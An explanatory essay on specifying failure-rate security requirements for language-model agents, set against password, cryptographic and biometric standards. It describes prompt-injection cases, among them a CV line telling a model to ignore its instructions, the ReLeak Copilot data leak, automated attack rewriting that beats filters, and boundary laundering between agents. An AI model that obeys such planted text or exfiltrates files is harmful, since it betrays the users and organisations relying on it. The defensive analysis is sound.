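# Writing security requirements for components that fail at a nonzero rate

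## What a security requirement says, and what changes when a component fails at random

A security requirement states what a system must prevent or guarantee, even while someone is trying to make it do otherwise. Buyers write these requirements into contracts, engineers write them into designs, and evaluators check the finished system against them. Most are absolute, such as that a stranger must never read the file or that an unsigned update must never install. That wording suits a component that either contains a flaw or does not, but it fits badly when the component is a language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word), a face recogniser, or a filter that tries to detect attacks. Each of these gets some share of its cases wrong, and nobody knows how to reduce that share to zero. A requirement for such a component has to specify a rate,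 so somebody has to decide what counts as a failure, how many failures are too many, and how to test whether the component stays within that limit.

### Assets, threats and absolute wording

The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, names the parts of a requirement. An asset is something its owner values, such as the contents of a file. A threat is an adverse action by an agent on an asset; one of the standard's examples is a skilled, paid hacker remotely copying confidential files from a company network. The author sets an objective to counter the threat, then spells it out in functional requirements, which describe the property the product must have. Separate assurance requirements specify what the evaluator must test or inspect to gain confidence that the product has that property.

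In this scheme, the uncertainty comes from the checking and not from the required property. The standard's sample objectives cover the content of "all files" that pass between a product and a server, or the identity of "all users", and none of them makes an exception for a small fraction of cases. More checking makes hidden vulnerabilities less likely, but it doesn't change what the objectives require. However, the Common Criteria allow an author to counter a threat by diminishing it without removing it, for example by reducing the likelihood that an attack succeeds. A rate would therefore fit the framework, though the sample objectives contain no numbers.

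Absolute wording is justified in requirements for ordinary software, as SQL injection illustrates. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of SQL into a web form, and a carelessly written site passes it to the database, which runs it as a command. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends its own command and the visitor's text separately. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the database can then never interpret the text as an instruction. This removes the flaw completely, even for inputs that nobody has tried, so it is reasonable to require that SQL injection never happen.

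Prompt injection looks like the same problem. An attacker places text in material that a language model reads, and the model follows that text as if it were an instruction from its user. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may well comply, even though the candidate only submitted a CV and had no access to the recruiter's system. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as a single run of text, from which it predicts what comes next, and there is no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

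No equivalent of the parameterised query exists for this, and David C thinks there may never be one. Developers can lower the share of attacks that work by training a model to give priority to genuine instructions or by marking off the untrusted text. A filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" does not block its endless rewordings. The security company Barracuda has already found phishing messages designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people who use them, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026).

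A repair also achieves something different here. On 3 December 2026, researchers at Cato AI Labs disclosed three attacks, collectively named ReLeak, that got past the prompt-injection defences of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email that the victim never opened could make the assistant leak confidential data. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft has patched all three and that Cato knows of no affected customers. But the same team had exposed a similar flaw a year earlier. Each patch closed a route and new routes turned up, which is roughly what one would expect if the underlying susceptibility remained.

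### Where a failure rate comes from

Some of the unpredictability comes from the component itself. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and then usually draws one at random, so the same email can lead to a harmless summary on one run and a leaked file on the next. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain on behalf of their users, ran the model Qwen3.5-9B through the same scenarios three times, each with a different seed (the number that starts the random draws). The model followed injected instructions in 57, 46 and 47 percent of cases. Another model, Gemma-4-E4B, did so in 19, 19 and 22 percent. These percentages rest on fewer cases than the models' overall success rates, which barely changed, so some variation is expected. Fixing the seed would not have eliminated the variation, because the software that ran the models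 handles requests in batches and does not reproduce its output exactly, even with the same seed. Measurement adds more noise. *The Great Pretender* (2026) treats the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that succeed, as a random variable because both the model's output and the grader's verdict can change between runs.

Reliability engineers concluded long ago that a failure rate makes sense even for a component with no randomness in it. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, Littlewood and Strigini (1997) consider such a program. If it fails once on a particular input, it will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault. But the engineer does not know which of the possible inputs cause failures, or which inputs future use will bring, and probability is the way to express that uncertainty. The series of failures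 that a user experiences is therefore not deterministic, even though the fault is. Littlewood and Strigini complain that the usual label for design faults, "systematic", misleads people into thinking that they can reason about such faults without probability.

Learned components often combine the two. A frozen image classifier may give the same answer to the same picture every time and still be wrong about many pictures, in ways that nobody can list in advance. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) attributes the significant error rates of such components partly to incomplete sensing, such as when one object hides another from a camera, and partly to their statistical nature. A learned component's training examples in effect replace the written functional specification that a conventional component has, and they can never cover every input. The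 report cites a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background, a fault that did not come from any line of code an engineer could correct.

### The basic formula

To put a number on the uncertainty about inputs, engineers use an operational profile, the probability distribution of inputs that a component meets in ordinary use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out the calculation for a deterministic program:

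p = Σ F(x) × P(x)

The sum runs over every possible input x. F(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not, and P(x) is the probability of x under the operational profile. The result, p, is the failure rate, or the probability that the program fails on the next input. Engineers in functional safety, which deals with protective equipment, call p the probability of failure on demand, because they care about whether the protection works when it is needed.

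Suppose a program reads the dates on invoices and crashes only when the date is 29 February. If a firm's invoices fall evenly across the calendar, one in 1,461 has that date, and p is about 0.07 percent. A second firm runs the same program but dates every invoice to the last day of the month. Four years contain 48 such days, one of them a 29 February, so for this firm p is about 2 percent. A failure rate is therefore incomplete without an operational profile, which is also Zhao's main contention about language models.

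The formula also shows how much a repair helps. A successful fix eliminates what Littlewood and Strigini call a "failure region", a set of failing inputs, and p drops by the total probability of those inputs. The size of the drop can vary greatly between faults. Zhao recounts a 1984 study by E. N. Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years on average. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A maintenance team with limited time is therefore better off leaving the 5,000-year faults alone.

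For a component that samples its output, F(x) is the fraction of runs on which the component fails when it receives x, so F(x) can be between 0 and 1. The rest of the formula stays the same.

### When an attacker picks the inputs

All of this assumes that P(x) describes inputs that arrive for reasons unconnected with the component's weaknesses. An attacker breaks that assumption. Someone who knows about the leap-day fault and wants to crash the invoice program will date every invoice 29 February. Every input then fails, so p is 1, even though the program hasn't changed. Similarly, an attacker who discovers one of Adams's 5,000-year faults can trigger it the same day, and repeatedly after that. Ranking faults by how often ordinary users encounter them is therefore sound practice for reliability but poor practice for security.

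The best defence of absolute requirements is that a deterministic program has a failure rate of either 0 or 1 against an attacker who knows the failing inputs, so the right question is whether a flaw exists. A component that samples can have a failure rate in between. The most effective text an attacker can find might work on one run in a hundred, in which case p is 0.01 each time the attacker sends it. This rate is a property of the component and would remain even if its owner knew everything about it.

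Real attackers seldom know the best input at the start. They search for it, so P(x) changes over time. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) asked how much of reliability theory would apply to security if a breach, meaning any departure from the security requirements, took the place of a failure. Their answer was mixed. Attackers abandon approaches that do not work and invent others that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined, so there is never a fixed operational profile. The owner and the attacker will also assign different probabilities to the same breach, because the owner might know exactly which inputs are dangerous but not which will arrive, while the attacker chooses what to send without knowing what it will do. Littlewood and colleagues still thought probability could be useful. They argued that an inventive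 attacker and a perverse accident look much alike to the owner, since both produce inputs the owner had not thought of. They left the extent of this resemblance to be determined by empirical work.

Others limit the use of probability more strictly. *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020), a paper in mathematical logic, assigns probabilities to the inputs within each possible situation but not to the situations themselves, because defenders do not usually know the distribution of malicious inputs and must reason about the worst case. The paper acknowledges a weakness in this approach, which is that there may be infinitely many possible situations, and then no one can check them all. Zhao likewise restricts the formula to reliability, warning that a low average failure probability does not by itself establish security.

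An average failure rate over ordinary inputs understates the danger, and no one can compute the worst case over every conceivable input. A requirement can instead set a limit, p0, on the failure rate per attempt, where an attempt is one occasion on which an attacker's input reaches the component. It can also specify which attackers the limit covers, including their skill, access and number of attempts. People disagree about whether any p0 above zero is acceptable when someone is actively trying to cause the failure, and the answer depends on which security property is at stake.

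### The mail assistant

A fictitious company has given its staff an AI assistant, built on a language model, that reads their incoming mail, can open files on the company's servers and can send mail on their behalf. The danger, which ReLeak demonstrated, is that a message from outside contains hidden instructions and the assistant follows them, sending a confidential file to a stranger. All the numbers in this example are invented.

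| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Employees whose mail the assistant reads | 10,000 |
| Messages it handles | 50 million a year |
| Messages that carry hidden instructions | 20,000 a year |
| Harm | A confidential file sent to an outsider |
| Harm that the company tolerates | 0.1 such events a year |
| Wrongful sends that the recipient check stops | 95% |

Each of the 20,000 messages counts as one attempt. A real company would have to estimate that number, and its estimate would probably be poor. The tolerance of 0.1 events a year means one event every ten years on average. It applies to files that leave the company, regardless of what the model did.

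The last row refers to ordinary code that checks the recipients of every message the assistant tries to send. This control is deterministic, meaning it gives the same answer every time, and it does not depend on the model's judgement. David C recommends putting more effort into such safeguards than into keeping malicious text away from the model. This one stops only 95 percent of wrongful sends because its rules are imperfect. For example, it might allow any address at a firm the company does business with, including that of someone who should never see the file. Because the code is deterministic, the 5 percent it misses depends entirely on which addresses the attackers use.

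## Deciding which properties may be given a failure rate at all

Some security engineers would refuse to choose a limit, because they think any failure rate above zero is unacceptable once someone is attacking. Simon Willison, the open-source developer who named prompt injection, made the best-known version of this argument. He wrote in *How to stop AI’s “lethal trifecta”* that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will find whatever gets through the remaining 1 percent. Willison was answering an Economist article of the same title, which urged AI developers to think like Victorian engineers, who overbuilt because they could not trust their iron. He mostly agrees with the comparison, but not for security. An attacker looks for the weak girder and loads it deliberately, instead of waiting for a heavy load to reach it by chance.

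### Testing the premises

The argument holds only if attempts take the attacker almost no money or effort, failed attempts go unnoticed, an attack that works once will work again, and a single success does all the damage.

Repeated attempts against a language model take little effort. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that uses one language model to rewrite the text it plants for another. Its only feedback is how often each version succeeds, and it has no information about which defence is in place. The attacks were tested on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model. PIGuard, a filter trained to recognise injections, blocked all of a standard set of fixed attacks, but the rewritten attacks succeeded against it 28 percent of the time. Five defences kept the success rate of the fixed attacks near zero on that agent, and only one of them,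 Progent, did the same against the rewritten attacks. Progent restricts which tools the agent may call and does not judge the text.

The premise about detection is weaker. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, and that the failed tool calls they cause along the way can expose them. But an attacker who subscribes to the same commercial assistant can refine the attack on a private account, and then the victim's logs will contain only the finished attack.

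Attackers can reuse a successful attack, at least in part. Ma and colleagues had their attacker tune a single text to work across many user requests, since someone who plants instructions in a hotel review can't know what the reader's agent will be doing. Willison's argument is strongest if the remaining 1 percent is texts that work every time, and much weaker if even the best text works on only one run in a hundred. Real systems seem to lie in between. A short search raised PIGuard's failure rate from 0 to 28 percent, but the tuned attacks still failed most of the time.

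Whether one successful attack does all the damage depends on what the model can reach. A stolen signing key might be ruinous, while one leaked file is usually a bounded loss. At Willison's 1 percent, the mail company's 20,000 malicious messages would produce 200 wrongful sends a year, of which the recipient check would stop 190. Ten files a year would still get out, a hundred times what the company tolerates. So 99 percent is too low here too, but a sufficiently small failure rate would meet the company's limit. Willison's argument would rule out every nonzero failure rate only if all four premises held in full.

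Defenders of rates also point out that security already relies on mechanisms with a known chance of failure. A random guess matches a four-digit PIN once in 10,000 tries, and banks accept this because the machine allows only a few tries and the account holds only so much money. The comparison is fair, but it makes the language model look better than it should, for two reasons. The PIN's rate follows from counting the possible PINs, whereas a model's rate is an estimate based on attacks that somebody thought of. A bank can also block a card after three wrong guesses, but a company that receives mail from strangers cannot limit an attacker's tries this way, because a blocked sender will write from a new address. For the mail assistant, limiting the damage is therefore more promising than limiting the number of tries.

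### Official advice since December 2025

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a position between Willison's and the Economist's. David C, writing for the NCSC, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused-deputy attack, someone who lacks a privilege tricks a program that has it into using it on their behalf. Programmers can fix this weakness in an ordinary program, but it may never be possible to fix a language model in the same way. David C therefore advises owners to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. If they can't accept it, they may have chosen a poor use for a language model. David C also warns buyers to beware of any product whose maker promises to "stop" prompt injection.

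A risk that an owner knowingly tolerates is in effect a failure rate without a number, and David C doesn't supply one. The NCSC's later statements take the same approach. In May 2026 it advised that an agent whose actions an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that in a post of 20 August, which formal guidance will eventually replace, the NCSC warned organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model. Where the consequences of failure exceed what an organisation will tolerate, the NCSC suggests extra safeguards, which the technology news site DIGIT says include classifiers, deterministic provers and wider technical controls. Classifiers have a failure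 rate too, so the NCSC evidently doesn't share Willison's view that such tools are useless for security, though it doesn't want anyone to depend on them alone.

### Enforcing the property in code

If ordinary code can enforce a security property, the requirement should be absolute and should apply to that code. The model then needs no requirement for that property, because the code must enforce it even if the model does whatever the attacker wants.

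The recipient of a message is a good candidate. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, express one such rule as a formula:

AG(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted)

AG means "in every state along every path", so the formula requires that every direct message the agent sends goes to a recipient the system trusts. A program called a model checker tests the agent's whole plan against the formula before the agent runs any of it. The checker simplifies loops conservatively, so it may reject a safe plan.

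Such a formula is meaningful only if code can inspect the agent's plan and trace where each piece of data came from. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, makes both possible. It grew out of Willison's earlier proposal to use two language models, in which a privileged model receives only the user's request and chooses which tools to use, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the flaw that the DeepMind team found in the earlier proposal. For example, a user might ask the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send Bob a reminder. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and hidden text in the email can make it return the attacker's address instead. The reminder then goes to the wrong person,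 even though the plan is exactly what the user wanted.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the reminder, the program fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and calls the function that sends mail. A custom interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may read it. The address came from an email, so its tag marks it as untrusted. Before the interpreter calls the sending function, it checks the call against a policy, such as one that allows mail only to trusted recipients. If the address isn't among them, the interpreter can refuse the call or ask the user.

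CaMeL therefore has two separate protections. The privileged model fixes its plan before the email is read, so hidden text cannot add a step. The policies then restrict what data may flow into the planned steps. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show how much each protection contributes in the banking part of AgentDojo, a widely used test in which an agent does ordinary tasks with data that contains attacks. Of 144 combinations of task and attack, 97 needed a step that would normally never appear in the plan, such as a payment during a request to summarise recent transactions, so only the other 47 tested the policies.

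### Gaps in the guarantee

Neither protection covers everything a user might call a successful attack. Untrusted data can still decide which of a plan's existing branches the interpreter follows. CaMeL also trusts whatever the user types. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that it doesn't inspect what the agent finally shows to a person. A summary might repeat a line from a document telling the reader to forward the file to an outside address, and the reader might do it.

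The interpreter itself has faults. Garby and colleagues describe a program that can reveal whether a bank balance is high. In simplified form, the program sets a flag to "rich" and then resets it if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the reset never runs, so the interpreter never marks the flag as secret, even though the flag reveals that the balance is high. A policy that stops secret data from leaving would let the flag through. This is an ordinary software flaw that a programmer can remove, so the requirement to remove it should be absolute.

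Another gap appears when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL: one read a database of job applicants, one sent notifications, and an orchestrator instructed the other two. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well. The database agent and the orchestrator both stuck to their plans, but the orchestrator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so it trusted the instruction and added an email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, if even one tool in such a hierarchy of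 agents returns untrusted data, some user request makes the same attack possible.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and data, and the receiving agent's planner never sees the data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The proof that this works covers agents arranged as a tree, each with a single parent, and assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency. The current software uses CaMeL's interpreter, so it also has the fault that Garby and colleagues found.

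### Attack success and lost work

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked cases for each model and setting. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2 percent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and in none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded when each agent had its own CaMeL used boundary laundering.

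The argument about how the interpreter works justifies an absolute requirement, because it applies equally to attacks that nobody has tried. The test result alone does not, since zero successes in 949 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 percent, which would mean 80 messages a year for the mail company. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and one of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted all of them without any defence.

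This security substantially lowers task success. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points, or 0.85 for the strongest two. Most of the failures arose because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data, and couldn't add a step if the data later made one necessary. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without data policies. Other groups have tested single-agent CaMeL on AgentDojo, in some cases with the policies switched on. Two of the resulting papers, *Kairos* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026), compare it with their own defences.

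| Test of CaMeL | Policies | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, banking | Off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, banking | On | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5, banking | Off | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5, banking | On | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 |
| *Kairos*, all suites | On | 0.4% | 40.4% (87.0% without CaMeL) |
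| *SecureClaw*, all suites | As released | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |

An assistant that finishes only a third of its work is hard to sell, and the attack figures are low partly because so much work is unfinished. *MetaPermit* (2026), which ran CaMeL on MiniMax-M2.7, reports 5,581 attacked runs in which both the attack and the user's task failed. In 4,706 of them, the agent stopped after at most two tool calls. Since an agent can avoid leaking data by doing nothing, a buyer who writes an absolute security clause should also set a minimum for completed tasks. Otherwise, a supplier could satisfy the contract with a useless product.

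The loss depends partly on design. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planning model can approve particular uses of untrusted data before any attacker's text arrives. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of the 48 banking tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. No rule about where data comes from can separate the genuine bill from the forged one, since both arrive in the same file and the user asked the agent to follow it. The agent has to judge the content of the text, and because that judgement will sometimes be wrong, the requirement for these cases has to be a failure rate.

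### Two clauses for the mail assistant

The mail company's recipient check can be split along the same line. Code can look up an address on a list without error, so the company can write an absolute clause:

*The mail server shall refuse every message that the assistant tries to send unless each recipient is on the approved list. The assistant shall have no means of changing the list or of sending data outside by another route.*

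Ariel Fogel, a security researcher quoted in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), describes attacks in which an agent's own output changed the boundaries of the sandbox meant to contain it. In other attacks, a list of approved commands made the attack easier because it already contained everything the attacker needed.

A tester can verify the clause without relying on the model's judgement. *Bounded Agents* (2026) does this for a different control, using a test that inserts the malicious tool call directly, as if an attacker had already taken over the model, and checks whether the control stops it. For the mail company, a single message to an unlisted address would show a breach.

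A check that meets this clause perfectly still misses 5 percent of wrongful sends, including some to partner firms. These misses come from the gap between the rule and what the company actually wants, not from a malfunction in the code. The company could tighten the rule by attaching a list of permitted readers to every confidential file, much as CaMeL's tags do. The check would then catch a file being sent to the wrong person at the right firm, but 10,000 employees would have to keep those lists accurate. The alternative is to ask an employee to approve each doubtful message, but human approvers have a failure rate too. People who see many such requests start to approve them without reading, and Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

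Whatever the company decides about reader lists, some messages will have an acceptable address, and only the meaning of the request will show that the file should not be sent. For these cases, the company needs a second clause that limits how often the model may follow hidden instructions. An attacker who controls a mailbox at a partner firm will aim for these cases, so the company can't treat them as unimportant.

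### When the answer is not to deploy

Some properties suit neither kind of clause. Suppose the assistant could also release large payments based on an emailed invoice. Code can cap the amount and restrict the payees, but if a single forged invoice within those rules could ruin the company, the tolerable failure rate would be too low for any practical test to confirm. The company should then not let the model release these payments. The same applies if the assistant is safe only under rules so strict that it can no longer do its job.

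Withholding a power is often less of a sacrifice than abandoning the product. The mail assistant has all three parts of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Willison would remove one of them, generally the way to send information out. An assistant that drafts replies but leaves the sending to an employee cannot mail a file to a stranger by itself. David C cites another rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes text from some party has only that party's privileges. The assistant then could not open internal files while reading an outsider's email. The paper that Willison discusses in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) is explicit that such protection limits what an agent can do, since its designs work by preventing the agent from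 solving arbitrary tasks.

Fogel warns that researchers have seen attacks succeed with only two of the three elements present. If the model can't send email itself, an employee who sends its draft without checking the recipient would complete the attack. Before the company counts a removed power as an absolute protection, it has to check that nobody routinely uses that power for the model.

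## Failure rates already written into security standards for passwords, biometrics and cryptography

The mail company's second clause limits how often the model may follow hidden instructions. For at least 25 years, governments and industry groups have written similar limits into security standards for passwords that someone might guess, fingerprint readers that might accept a stranger, and encryption that might very rarely produce the wrong key. Biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by their faces, fingers or other traits, are the closest precedent, because a face recogniser also learns its task from examples and then meets people who try to fool it. Passwords are simpler, but the clauses for them already show most of the difficulties.

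### Guessing a password

In 2001 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published FIPS 140-2, a standard for the hardware and software that encrypt federal agencies' data. According to *A Comparison of the Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules in FIPS 140-1* (Snouffer, Lee and Oldehoeft, 2001), it was the first edition to specify how strong an authentication mechanism such as a password check had to be. The standard, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Lee, Smid and Snouffer, 2001), requires that a single random attempt have less than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of succeeding, and that all attempts within one minute together have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance. The same limits apply to guessing a password and to being wrongly accepted by a biometric reader.

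The second limit in effect restricts the speed of guessing. A random seven-digit PIN has ten million possible values, so the device can allow up to 99 guesses a minute. A random six-digit PIN fails the first limit, because the chance of guessing it is exactly 1 in 1,000,000 and the standard requires a lower chance. Neither limit covers a long attack. At 99 guesses a minute, an attacker could try every seven-digit PIN in 70 days unless something else stopped the attack.

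The next edition, FIPS 140-3, relies more on the type of mechanism. *CMVP Approved Authentication Mechanisms* (Schaffer, 2020) lists the types a product may use at each of four security levels but gives no failure rates. For example, a password is enough at level 2, while level 4 requires a cryptographic device or program that also needs a second factor. Schaffer refers suppliers to NIST's guidelines on logging in for the details and asks them to justify any departure.

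The current version of those guidelines, NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, generally limits an account to 100 consecutive failed attempts, after which the service must disable the authenticator. Against a six-digit one-time code, 100 guesses have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. NIST chose the limit to balance that chance against the trouble of recovering locked accounts. However, the service should reset the count whenever the real user logs in, so a patient attacker can get more than 100 guesses. An attacker who makes 100 guesses on each of 10,000 accounts can also expect to get past the code on one of them.

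### Strength of function

Version 2 of the Common Criteria used words to rate mechanisms that an attacker could defeat by guessing or trying combinations, even if the programmer had made no mistake. The rating was called strength of function. "Basic" meant adequate protection against a casual breach by an attacker with low attack potential, "medium" against a straightforward or intentional breach by one with moderate potential, and "high" against a planned or organised breach by one with high potential. An author could add a specific measure, such as a guessing probability, but the rating did not require one.

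Version 3.1, published in 2006, dropped the separate rating and made the question part of the general vulnerability analysis, in which evaluators estimate how much time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment an attack would take. The old rating covered only direct attacks on the mechanism, so a product could have a highly rated password check that an attacker could bypass. Evaluators already had to assess bypasses on much the same scale of attacker effort, so a single analysis could cover both.

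FIPS 140-2 sets a probability limit but assumes random attempts, which is optimistic for passwords that people choose themselves. The Common Criteria ratings describe the attacker, but buyers can't tell from them how many failures to expect.

### Rates that come from mathematics

Some cryptographic methods also fail at a known rate, even when everyone uses them correctly. FIPS 203, which NIST published in 2024, specifies ML-KEM, a way for two computers to agree on a secret key that is meant to withstand quantum computers. The method hides the secret with random noise. Very occasionally the noise is so large that the recipient works out a different key from the sender. NIST gives the probability of this for each of the three versions of ML-KEM:

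| Version | Probability that the two keys differ |
|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 2^−138.8 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 2^−164.8 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 2^−174.8 |

The first of these rates is about one in 6 × 10^41. Mathematicians can calculate it because they know the exact distribution of the noise, but it is too small for anyone to confirm by testing.

These failures also matter for security, because in schemes of this type they can reveal information about the recipient's private key, which gives attackers a reason to cause them. ML-KEM makes this hard by computing the noise from a hash of the sender's random message and the recipient's public key. The recipient's software repeats the computation and refuses to use the result if it doesn't match. An attacker can still search for messages that produce large noise, but cannot choose the noise directly. The mail assistant has no such protection, since anyone outside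 the company can write anything in an email.

NIST also specifies error rates for the tests that monitor sources of random numbers. Encryption depends on these sources, and a broken one might start repeating itself. In SP 800-90B (2018), the repetition count test raises an alarm when the same value appears C times in a row, where

C = 1 + ⌈−log₂(α) / H⌉

α is the false-alarm probability the designer accepts, H measures the unpredictability of each sample in bits, and the brackets mean rounding up. In NIST's example, H is 2, so the best guess at the next value is right a quarter of the time, and α is 2^−20, or about one in a million. The alarm goes off after 11 identical values. That might suit a slow source, but a source that produces a million samples a second would raise a false alarm roughly every second. With α at 2^−40, the alarm would need 21 identical values, and the same source would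 raise a false alarm about every two weeks.

Designers may use their own tests instead, but NIST limits how often those tests can miss a failure. If one value from the source in the example starts to appear half the time instead of a quarter, the test must have at least a 50 percent chance of detecting the change within 50,000 samples. This requirement is less lax than it sounds because the test runs continuously and gets another chance with the next 50,000. An attack filter has no second chance once an email has caused a leak.

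### Strangers at the fingerprint reader

Testers have to measure the failure rate of a face recogniser because no one can calculate it this way. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, certifies biometric products that accredited laboratories have tested. Version 4.1 of its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) covers readers that unlock a login device and services that compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document. A false accept lets a stranger in, and a false reject turns away the right person. A spoof is a fake, such as a printed photo or a gelatine finger, that an attacker presents to the sensor.

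| Certification | Test subjects | False accepts | False rejects | Accepted spoofs, each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |
| Face identity check, level 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7%, and 4% over all kinds |
| Face identity check, level 2 | 100 | 0.033% | 7%, or 5% with a digital reference photo | 7%, and 4% over all kinds |

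The spoof tests use 15 subjects at every level. At BioLevels 1 and 2, where the laboratory's test is small, the supplier must also submit its own test data to support a false accept rate of 0.01 percent. One passage in the rules contradicts the table. It assigns the 1 percent limit to BioLevels 1 and 1+, and the 0.01 percent limit to BioLevels 2 and 2+. The table must be right, because a test with 25 people is far too small to confirm a rate of 0.01 percent.

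The laboratory measures false rejects by having each subject enrol and then try to log in ten times. To measure false accepts, it stores the recordings and later compares each person's with everyone else's enrolled face or finger, which gives 29,890 different pairs for 245 people. In software reliability terms, the false accept rate describes an operational profile of strangers who aren't trying to log in as someone else. FIDO Alliance warns that this rate "does not provide any information" about a dedicated attack.

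The laboratory must account for chance in the measured error rate by bootstrapping. It draws a new group of 245 at random from the actual subjects, allowing repeats, and recalculates the error rate. After at least 1,000 such draws, it finds the value below which 80 percent of the results lie. That value, not just the measured rate, must be below the limit to pass. FIDO resamples people as well as individual comparisons, which is sensible because one person with an unusually common-looking face could cause many of the false accepts.

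In FIDO's simulation of 298,900 comparisons, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow 29 false accepts if the laboratory simply divided false accepts by comparisons. The 80 percent rule allows about 23, and a 95 percent rule would allow about 17, so FIDO's choice is fairly lenient. A product whose true rate is exactly at the limit has about a one in five chance of passing.

If there are no errors at all, the laboratory can use a shortcut called the rule of three. After N trials without an error, the upper bound at 95 percent confidence is about 3/N. At 80 percent it is 1.61/N, because a component with that failure rate would get through N trials without an error only one time in five. The rule explains the sizes of the test groups:

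| Subjects | Pairs | Upper bound at 80%, no errors | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 300 | 0.54% | 1% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.0325% | 0.033% |
| 245 | 29,890 | 0.0054% | 0.01% |

By FIDO's calculation, 180 subjects would have been enough for the last row, while a 95 percent rule would need 245. The extra subjects are useful because the shortcut treats the pairs as independent trials, even though the same people appear in many of them.

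### Spoofs

FIDO sorts spoofs into levels by the effort they take, using factors derived from the Common Criteria. A layman can carry out a Level A attack within a day using ordinary equipment, for example by printing someone's photo from social media. A Level B attack takes up to a week and some proficiency, or needs better source material, such as a video of the victim. Level C covers expert attacks, such as those using silicone masks. The laboratory tests six kinds of Level A spoof and eight of Level B, four of them tailored to the product's technology, but does not test Level C.

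The laboratory makes one spoof of each of the 14 kinds for each of the 15 subjects, 210 in all, and presents each spoof ten times, which gives 150 tries per kind. A product may accept up to 22 of those 150 under the 15 percent limit, or 10 under the 7 percent limit. A face identity check may also accept no more than 84 of the 2,100 tries overall. A product can meet this overall limit by being good against most kinds of spoof, so the limit gives little protection against an attacker who always uses the most effective kind.

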